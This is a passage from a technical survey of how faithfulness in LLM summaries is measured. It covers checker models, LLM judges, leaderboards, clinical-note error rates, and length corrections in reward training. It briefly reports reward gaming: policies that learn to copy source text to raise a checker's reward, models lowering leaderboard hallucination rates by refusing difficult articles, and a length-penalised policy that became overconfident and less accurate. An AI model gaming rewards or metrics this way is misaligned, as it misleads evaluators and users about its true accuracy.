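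In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) split summaries into sentences and checked each one separately. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents it has been given.) On FaithBench, this improved all seven specially trained checkers they tested, but did not clearly improve GPT-4o and o3-mini, two general models acting as judges. Smaller checkers may struggle to keep track of a whole summary at once.

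### Small trained checkers

A small trained checker takes a document and a claim and scores whether the document supports the claim, usually with 0.5 as the threshold for "supported". Training examples with realistic errors are hard to find in large enough numbers, so MiniCheck uses synthetic ones. One language model broke a claim into facts, and another wrote two sentences for each fact that supported it only when read together. The second model then wrote a document containing all these sentences, and other versions that each left one out. The full document supports the claim, but a version with a missing sentence usually doesn't. A model trained on these pairs has to check every fact and combine evidence across sentences.

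The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 existing entailment examples. It scored 74.7% on ten datasets, four of them drawn from summaries, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4. Vectara's HHEM is another widely used checker. Its open version has only 110 million parameters, but Vectara keeps most of its training details confidential.

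Trained checkers often do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested an existing checker trained on RAGTruth, a dataset with every unsupported phrase marked. They scored it with F1, which is high only if a checker finds most of the unsupported words and flags few others. The checker scored 0.835 on new summaries from RAGTruth and 0.323 on FaithBench. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's training summaries, and the checker kept predicting few errors on summaries that had more. Another checker, trained on examples that contained an error 96% of the time, flagged far too much when errors were rare.

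### Language models as judges

A general language model can also check a summary for unsupported claims without being specially trained to do so. Developers give it the source, the summary and instructions, and it returns a verdict, often with an explanation and the words it judges unsupported. When it fails, it typically misses a real error. In Bao and colleagues' error analysis, which covered 13 detectors, many of them language models, more than 70% of the mistakes made by 9 of the detectors were cases where they judged a summary consistent with its source even though it contained an unwanted error.

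These models are less reliable at identifying the type of error than at detecting that a sentence contains one. On FRANK, GPT-4 Turbo reached a balanced accuracy of 86% in detecting errors, but Song and colleagues found that it named the right type only 42% of the time. Guessing among the seven types would be right 14% of the time. GPT-4o did better on both tasks, with 92% and 53%.

Training a model to reason seems to help it detect unsupported claims more than prompting it to reason does. Bao and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, and all four did worse when prompted to reason step by step than when given a simple prompt. But o1-mini and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, did better than GPT-4o with either prompt. In Huang and Lane's tests, switching on GPT-5 mini's built-in reasoning raised its F1 from 0.425 to 0.498 across six tasks.

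Tamber and colleagues instead improved the judge by giving it examples. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a language model other summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked, before it judges a new one. On FaithBench, where each passage has ten summaries, the judge received the annotations for the other nine. These examples show which details of the article are easy to get wrong and how strict the annotators were. With more examples, FaithJudge caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms.

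FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, so it suits a leaderboard that compares models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't be used to check a single summary of a new document.

### How accurate the detectors are

FaithBench is a deliberately hard benchmark for detectors of unsupported claims. Bao and colleagues ran five popular detectors on a large collection of summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The first version (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best detectors were near 50%, with a top balanced accuracy of 57.65%. The published version has more summaries and detectors, and its best result is 62.31%, from a claim-level method using GPT-4o. Because Bao and colleagues selected passages that detectors disagreed on, these figures understate how well the detectors would do on ordinary summaries.

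Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on FaithBench and three easier datasets, excluding FaithBench summaries whose only errors were benign or questionable. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy when it judged a whole summary at once.

| Detector | AggreFact (news, older systems) | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
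| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

Showing o3-mini annotated examples, as FaithJudge does, raised its score on FaithBench by about 15 percentage points, to 84.0%. Comparing that score with the 62.31% in the original FaithBench paper would exaggerate the gain, because the earlier test included borderline cases. FaithJudge also agreed with human annotators better than a judge without examples did on a selection of RAGTruth summaries. HHEM and GPT-4o may have scored lower on FaithBench because they were among the detectors that Bao and colleagues used to choose its passages.

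An automatic detector with an accuracy of 84% can still give a badly wrong error rate. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 error-free ones. If it performed equally well on a collection where 10% of the summaries were unfaithful, it would flag about 20% of them, twice the true rate, and only two in five of the flagged summaries would be unfaithful.

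Newer models do well on the older datasets. GPT-5 Mini matched the original labels on 86% of QAGS-C summaries and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 88%. After Atasoy and colleagues corrected labels, these figures rose to 90% and 96%. But they reviewed only cases of disagreement, so any mistake both models shared with the original annotators still counts as correct.

FaithBench remains difficult. In Huang and Lane's results from October 2026, GPT-5 mini had the highest F1 for finding the sentences with errors, at only 0.493, and none of the six trained checkers scored above 0.389. These F1 scores are not comparable with balanced accuracy. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

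Some of the apparent failures may again come from bad labels. Across all six tasks, GPT-5 mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that annotators had marked as errors. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to sort these, and it attributed 64% to mistakes in the labels. It classed another 14% as overgeneralisations, 11% as unsupported details and 7% as statements attributed to the wrong source. No human checked this sorting, so the percentages are rough.

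### Benign additions, inferences and omissions

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information from outside the source, such as calling Paris the capital of France when the article only mentions the city. Better detection alone therefore can't settle how to treat these benign additions. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst error was benign and flagged the other 34.

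Detectors also have difficulty telling supported inferences from unsupported ones. Suppose a source says that a shop opened in 1990 and closed 12 years later. A summary saying that it closed in 2002 is faithful, although the source never states that date. If another source says that a mayor resigned the day after an audit, a summary might say that the mayor resigned because of it. That claim also combines two facts from the source, but the source doesn't support the causal link. A strict detector may reject both summaries, and a lenient one may accept both.

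Omissions are even harder to detect, because a claim-level checker examines only the claims in the summary. A summary could report that a drug relieved headaches but leave out that it doubled the risk of stroke. The summary would still score 100%, because the source would support every claim in it.

### Why checkers favour copied text

Nearly any checker gives a high score to a sentence copied from the source, because the source contains the same words, and that score is usually correct. A paraphrase can be just as faithful, but checkers sometimes fail to detect that different words have the same meaning. They then score the paraphrase lower than the copied sentence, even though the content is identical.

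Trained checkers can also learn to use a summary's overlap with the source as a shortcut. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses two faithfulness tests, notes that overlap is a weaker clue to faithfulness on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries mostly reword the article, than on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories.

Copying does not guarantee faithfulness. A summary that copied only Trippler's first sentence would match the source word for word but misrepresent Trippler, who takes part of it back in the next sentence. Copying can also make a summary useless. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid all unsupported claims by reproducing the whole article. Copying is a bigger problem when developers use a checker's score as a training reward, because the model can then learn to copy.

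### How length changes the score

Even with a perfect detector, the error rate depends on what it counts. Suppose the source supports each claim in a summary with probability $p$, independently of the others. A summary with $n$ claims is free of errors with probability

$$P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

If each claim has a probability of $p = 0.97$ of being right, a 5-claim summary is free of errors 86% of the time and a 15-claim summary 63% of the time, even though the writer is equally careful in both. For the 15-claim summary to be free of errors 86% of the time, the writer would have to get 99% of claims right.

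Real texts can contain many more claims than this. *MiniCheck* cites a set of biographies, 110 to 150 words long, with 26 to 41 separate facts each. If each fact had a 97% chance of being correct, 45% of the texts with 26 facts would be free of errors, and 29% of those with 41. Biographies are unusually dense with facts, and the count also depends on how finely the method splits the text. Finer splitting can therefore change a summary's claim-level score even when its wording stays the same.

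Errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people may get several claims about them wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer summaries. If every summary were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 97% would be free of errors at any length. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent errors.

A detector's false alarms accumulate in the same way. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of supported claims will flag 14% of faithful 5-claim summaries and 37% of faithful 15-claim ones. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore look worse on a leaderboard because both the model and the detector have more chances to make a mistake.

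### What precision leaves out

Precision is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Longer summaries do not necessarily have lower precision, but a writer can raise it by leaving out less certain claims. Suppose a summary has ten claims, and the writer is 99% sure of five and 90% sure of the rest. Its expected precision is 94.5%. Cutting the five less certain claims raises this to 99%, but also removes 4.5 true claims on average. A summary with a single obvious claim could have the same precision.

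Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called F1 at K to counter this. It takes the number of supported claims $S$, the number of unsupported claims $U$, and a target number of supported claims $K$ that the evaluator chooses:

$$P = \frac{S}{S+U}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision, and $R_K$ is the share of the target that the text reaches. The combined score is high only if both are high, and it is zero if there are no supported claims. The next table applies the score to three invented summaries.

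| Summary | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1 at 5 | F1 at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Long | 14 | 3 | 82% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The short summary has the highest precision, the medium one has the highest F1 at 5 by a narrow margin, and the long one has the highest F1 at 15 by a clear margin. Choosing $K$ therefore in effect means choosing a length, and a $K$ that is too high encourages padding with true but trivial claims.

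The measure can also rank real models in the opposite order from precision. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used it with $K = 32$ on long answers to questions based on Wikipedia. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than the largest Llama 3.1 model (65% to 57%), but it reached less of the target (59% to 74%) and had a lower combined score (59% to 62%). *HalluLens* likewise avoids using precision alone because a model could benefit from writing a short paragraph.

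F1 at K counts supported claims without asking whether they matter. For a summary that is a serious gap, because the source contains many minor facts that a good summary should omit. FineSurE, the method from Song and colleagues, starts with a list of the source's key facts, which people write if possible and a language model writes otherwise. It reports three scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{sentences without errors}}{\text{all summary sentences}}$$

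$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts found in the summary}}{\text{all key facts}}$$

$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{summary sentences with a key fact}}{\text{all summary sentences}}$$

This report calls completeness "coverage". In the paper's example, a three-sentence summary has one sentence without errors (33% faithfulness), conveys three of the four key facts (75% completeness), and has two sentences that contain a key fact (67% conciseness). At least one sentence must therefore contain both a key fact and an error, which a single combined score would not show.

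FineSurE's conciseness score counts sentences, so it can miss wasted words. A sentence with one key fact and 30 words of padding counts as fully concise. Merging a whole summary into one long sentence could raise its conciseness to 100% without removing a word.

The scores correlate moderately well with human annotations. On a set of news summaries, the correlation was 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness when people wrote the key facts, and 0.57 and 0.44 when GPT-4 wrote them.

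A completeness score can catch omissions that a claim-level checker can't, but only if the missing information is on the list. For the airline interview, a list might include Trippler's rejection of the airlines' excuses but not the exception for weather. A summary without that exception would then not lose marks for leaving it out.

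## How often current models write unfaithful summaries

Most published rates of unfaithful summaries come from leaderboards, whose operators run the same checker on summaries by many language models. The rates depend heavily on the test. On the best-known leaderboard, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 2.4% in August 2025 and more than 10% a few months later, after the company that runs the leaderboard had replaced both the documents and the instructions. The rates in this section are for models from 2025 or earlier, many of which developers have since replaced.

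### What Vectara's leaderboard counts

Vectara, which sells software for detecting unsupported claims, publishes the *Hallucination Leaderboard*. For the August 2025 edition, each model wrote concise summaries of 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, using only the text provided. Vectara's commercial checker, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that scored below 0.5. A summary with one wrong date counts the same as a mostly invented one if both score below 0.5, and a small error that leaves the score at 0.6 doesn't count at all.

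The August 2025 rates ranged from 0.6% to 29.9%. Vectara calculated them on the 831 documents that every model had summarised, so the lowest rate represents about five flagged summaries. A rate of 1.5% on 831 documents has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the order among the top 20 models. Vectara used its own detector to flag the summaries, and its summariser ranked fifth, at 0.9%.

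In late 2025, when the top models' scores had become close, Vectara launched a harder version of its benchmark. It has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are texts Vectara calls high-complexity, such as a reference manual explaining which pins on a chip control how it starts up.

| Model | August 2025, short documents | Late 2025, longer and more varied documents |
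|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning effort, 4.9% with minimal | over 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for the May 2025 update | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate in the new version. In August 2025 it had ranked below more than 40 other models, some of which Vectara has since dropped. A good rank on short news stories evidently did not reliably predict performance on long technical documents.

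The documents probably explain much of the increase, because even within the new version, models had higher rates on longer and more complex articles. But Vectara also changed the prompt, which now tells models not to infer anything and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. For a 20,000-word article that allows 4,000 words, whereas most models' summaries in the old version averaged between 60 and 120 words. A longer summary has more room for errors. The checker may also raise more false alarms on long technical text, which would increase the rates even if the summaries were just as faithful.

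### Length and refusals

Vectara publishes each model's average summary length next to its rate, and the lengths vary widely. One rough way to adjust for this is to assume that errors are equally likely anywhere in a summary and independent of one another. If a model's summaries average $w$ words and a share $h$ of them contain an error, the expected share for 100-word summaries is

$$h_{100} = 1-(1-h)^{100/w}$$

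The next table applies this to three pairs of models from Vectara's August 2025 results.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Average words | Adjusted to 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4% | 69 | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5% | 116 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 58 | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | 7.7% | 139 | 5.6% |
| Flan-T5-large | 18.3% | 21 | 62.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 202 | 8.3% |

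Qwen3-1.7B and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same rate, but Claude's summaries are two thirds longer, so it made fewer errors per word. Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough for a phone, has a lower rate than DeepSeek R1 before the length adjustment and a higher one after it. The 62% for Flan-T5-large is not a realistic forecast, since nobody knows what that model would write at five times the length. The adjustment also doesn't account for coverage, and the leaderboard doesn't measure whether Claude's extra 47 words convey important points or are padding.

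Summary length only partly explains how models rank on unfaithful summaries. The original DeepSeek R1 wrote shorter summaries than DeepSeek V3 (77 words versus 88) but wrote unfaithful ones much more often.

A model can also lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, because the new version of Vectara's test calculates each model's rate only on the articles it agreed to summarise. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the articles, and a share $h$ of its answers are unfaithful. If it had to summarise every article, its rate would be between $ah$ and $ah + (1-a)$. For a model that answers 95% of the time with a 4% hallucination rate, the range is 3.8% to 8.8%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models leaves out those with an answer rate below 95%, which limits the problem but could still hide a difference of several percentage points. The old version avoided the problem by using the same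 831 documents for every model, after excluding 169 others, mostly because trigger words set off a model's content filter.

### The same models under other tests

Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the example-guided judge from Tamber and colleagues. The leaderboard's rates cover question answering and turning data into text as well as summarisation.

| Model | HHEM leaderboard, August 2025 | FaithJudge leaderboard, 2025 |
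|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | 7.7% | 9.8% |

Every rate is higher under FaithJudge, which is unsurprising because it detects more of the real errors and some of its articles come from FaithBench, a set chosen for difficulty. The order also changes. DeepSeek R1 has the worst rate of the six on the HHEM leaderboard and the best under FaithJudge. We can't tell from the overall rates whether this is because HHEM wrongly flagged R1's unusually long summaries or because R1 is better at the other tasks, though either may be true.

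Higher scores are better on Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which has 1,719 examples. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched it, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led nine models with 83.6%. The Decoder reported that the documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, that the tasks include summaries, question answering and rephrasing, and that the final score averages the verdicts of several judge models. A response fails if it doesn't adequately address the user's request, even if every claim in it is supported. This discourages evasive answers, but it also means the remaining 16.4% is not a rate of unfaithful responses or unfaithful summaries.

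Google DeepMind later made grounding one of four parts of a larger suite that also tests image understanding, recall from memory and web search. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 68.8, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. On Vectara's new leaderboard, the same model had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. A model can lead the suite's average by being good at search or recall, so these results don't conflict. Neither operator is neutral, since Google DeepMind makes Gemini and Vectara sells the detector.

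### Do reasoning models write less faithful summaries?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before answering. In late 2025 Vectara reported that several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, had hallucination rates above 10% on its new dataset, while much smaller or simpler models did better. The models compared also differ in many other ways. Vectara's August 2025 table allows closer comparisons, but only on short documents.

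| Comparison | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) and R1 (May 2025) | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 6.8% | 5.1% |

The original R1 and QwQ are the best evidence that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. R1's rate amounts to about 119 flagged summaries, against 32 for V3, a gap far too large to be chance. But R1 and QwQ were trained differently from the models next to them in the table, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gap disappears in the later DeepSeek pair, even though R1's summaries were 76% longer.

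Each of the last three rows compares a model with itself at different levels of reasoning, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. More reasoning did no clear harm in any of them. Claude's two rates differ by about one summary. GPT-5 had about 41 flagged summaries with minimal reasoning and 12 with high effort, and the high-effort summaries were also slightly longer. The pattern is less consistent for o4-mini, whose default setting had the lowest rate of all, 4.6%.

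Other tests also count against a general rule that reasoning makes models less faithful. Among the 12 models that Tamber and colleagues highlight from the FaithJudge leaderboard, the three with the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the updated R1, can all reason before answering. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong evaluation, tested 37 models in Chinese, including 15 reasoning models. It ranked GPT-5 first with reasoning on and second with reasoning set to automatic. The ranking combines faithfulness to a source with factual accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about summaries.

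Reasoning could still be harmful on the long documents in Vectara's new dataset. A model that works through a document may draw conclusions from it and put them in the summary, which the new prompt forbids. Some of those conclusions would be unsupported. Others, like the shop's closing date in the earlier example, would follow from the source but might still lower the model's score. Someone could distinguish the two kinds only by running one model on those articles with reasoning on and off, and having people read the flagged summaries.

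### Invented and omitted statements in clinical notes

None of these leaderboards counts omissions, which in medicine can be as dangerous as invented details. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted both in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians compared 450 notes written by a language model with the consultation transcripts. The researchers had used 18 combinations of prompts and note-writing steps to generate the notes. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes this kind of software.

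| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that clinicians checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

There were nine omissions for every invention. The percentages show a smaller gap, a little over two to one, because omissions are measured against the transcript and inventions against the note, and a transcript is nearly four times as long as a note. An error was major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of inventions were major, compared with 17% of omissions, but major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

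A rate per sentence also sounds much lower than a rate per summary. Clinicians found nothing invented in more than 98% of the sentences, but the notes averaged 29 sentences each. If the errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one invented sentence, and fewer would if the errors clustered. A 35% rate would be close to the bottom of Vectara's leaderboard, which counts whole summaries.

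The totals cover all 18 combinations, including prompts that the researchers later improved, so they don't describe the best version of the system. But clinicians read every sentence, which few other studies can match.

### Apple's news notifications

In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that condenses a stack of iPhone notifications into a line or two. That December the BBC complained about a summary of its alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. A summary of *New York Times* alerts said Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In January 2025 another summary called Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month.

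The Netanyahu error resembles the earlier blood-pressure example. "Arrested" is shorter and stronger than "subject to an arrest warrant", and a reader who sees only the notification cannot check it against the source. The summaries also appeared under the news organisation's name, so readers could easily mistake them for its own headlines.

No published evidence ties these errors to preference tuning. Apple has described using human feedback to train its models, but other plausible causes include the very little space for each summary, a model small enough to run on a phone, and the merging of unrelated alerts into one line. The error rate can't be calculated either, because Apple did not publish how many summaries the feature wrote or how many were wrong. A feature that runs on millions of phones can regularly produce false headlines even if it is wrong very rarely.

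### Comparing rates across tests

On Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 4.0%. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each overgeneralised in at least 26% of scientific summaries. Both results could be right, because the leaderboard's news stories contain fewer findings to overgeneralise than scientific papers do, and hallucination checkers can miss a change of scope.

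A developer who needs to summarise long contracts would therefore learn little from a model's rate on short news stories. The rates from Vectara's newer dataset are more relevant, and they can help narrow the choice of models because every model gets the same prompt and the same detector scores all the summaries. The developer would still have to check the chosen model's summaries of real contracts for errors, including missing clauses.

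The leaderboards are even less useful for judging a training method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B have similar rates on Vectara's August 2025 table, but they differ in size, pretraining data and much else besides preference tuning. The table also doesn't include any model both before and after tuning.

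## What happens to accuracy when summaries are made shorter

Shortening a summary removes some of its claims, along with any errors in them. It can also remove the words that kept the remaining claims accurate. Developers get shorter output mainly by correcting the reward model so that it stops overvaluing length, penalising length during training, or asking for brevity in the prompt. Most tests of these methods use general question answering rather than summarisation, and many don't check whether the shorter answers are still true.

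### Taking length out of the reward

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output layers, which together predict the labellers' choices. Training pushes one layer to track length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length layer and trains the policy on the other.

ODIN requires training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct the scores of an existing one. They fit a smooth curve of score against length across many outputs, then subtract it:

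$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

where $\hat r(\ell)$ is the typical score of an output about $\ell$ tokens long.

Fein and colleagues correct for length inside the reward model, with the same kind of subtraction they used to reduce its penalty on hedges. To find the direction that represents length, they had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Removing this direction narrowed the gap between the reward model's accuracy on concise and padded solutions. On RewardBench 2, the general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

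The correction can lower or raise the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length. On RewardBench 2, this correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, which had favoured long answers. It rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, for Skywork-Llama, which had penalised long-winded solutions in the mathematics test.

### Corrections that fail when the reward model has to choose

Lamparth and colleagues tested the last two corrections with best-of-N sampling. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, and five reward models each selected the answer they scored highest.

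Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length rose from 0.103 to 0.116 after the calibration from Huang, Qiu and colleagues. The calibration appeared to work because the average fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers to all the prompts.

Correcting a reward model's scores for length can create a bias towards short answers. Suppose a simple question gets answers of 50 and 100 tokens that both score 1, and a harder question gets answers of 400 and 450 tokens that both score 3. The reward model has no length bias on either question. Across all four answers, though, scores rise with length by about 0.0056 points per token. Subtracting that trend takes 0.28 points more from the longer answer to each question than from the shorter one, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

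The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It also shows how often a judge preferred the corrected reward model's pick to the original's, after an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After Fein and colleagues' correction | After calibration | Win rate, Fein and colleagues' correction | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
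| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion parameters | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration strengthened the length preference of three of the five reward models, and all three then favoured short answers. Two of them had previously favoured long ones. Fein and colleagues' correction moved all five models' correlations with length towards zero, but AllenAI-Llama's choices still did worse with the judge afterwards. On school mathematics problems, the chosen answers were right 62.1% of the time with no correction, 62.8% with Fein and colleagues' correction and 61.2% with calibration. Most of the loss under calibration came from AllenAI-Llama,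 whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they were comparing their own method with someone else's. They also used a single calibration strength rather than tuning it for each reward model.

### Penalising length during training

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(y)$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $\ell(y)$ is the length of the output and $\lambda$ is the cost of a token. The policy can now raise its reward either by improving an answer or by shortening it, and shortening is usually easier. When Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried such penalties, answers shrank quickly and the original reward fell at every strength they tested.

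Their alternative, group-relative rescaling, divides the reward instead:

$$R'(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y)}{1+\alpha\,\ell(y)/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers that GRPO samples for the same prompt, and $\alpha$, set to 0.33, controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose the average is 1,000 tokens, and one answer scores 0.8 with 1,500 tokens while another scores 0.5 with 500. Subtracting 0.4 points per 1,000 tokens leaves them with 0.2 and 0.3, so the worse answer ranks higher. Dividing the scores, as the formula does, gives 0.54 and 0.43, which keeps the better answer ahead. Division also leaves a reward of zero at zero, however short the answer is.

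This protection weakens when all the answers to a prompt score about the same. Even small reward differences due to length then become important, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group. Li and colleagues therefore discard groups in which every answer gets the top score. They also chose $\alpha$ so that a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always earn at least the group's average reward.

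They tested the method on two chat benchmarks, using Skywork-Llama as the reward model.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
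| | Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. With rescaling, the answers stayed close to their original length and scored slightly higher than the long ones, so the gain in score didn't require the extra thousand tokens. But these benchmarks use a language model to judge answers, so an answer could lose its hedges or gain a false claim and still score well.

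On mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, shorter output can be more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with rescaling solved 60.1% of a set of competition problems using an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after training with plain GRPO. However, four models that other developers had trained for shorter reasoning solved between 47.9% and 51.7%, all below the original model's 52.4%.

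### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues checked facts as well as length. In the GRPO experiment mentioned earlier, they trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times at each of three values of $\lambda$.

The researchers measured length on general prompts outside the training data. They measured accuracy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which the model had to answer from memory while stating its confidence. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

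| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
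| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |

With the stronger penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, while its MMLU accuracy held steady. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty probably caused them.

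The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because more answers were wrong. This accounted for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounted for the other 0.04.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing the reward for one feature leads the policy to exploit another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedges because hedges take up words and the reward model already dislikes them. They did not test whether the trained policy earned more reward by sounding confident, and their explanation does not account for why the policy got more trivia questions wrong.

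The strength of the penalty may matter as much as its presence. The milder penalty kept answers close to their original length of 192 tokens, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. Clear harm appeared when a stronger penalty pushed answers well below that length. Rescaling kept Qwen3-8B's answers near their original length, so it may have avoided this harm, but Li and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy.

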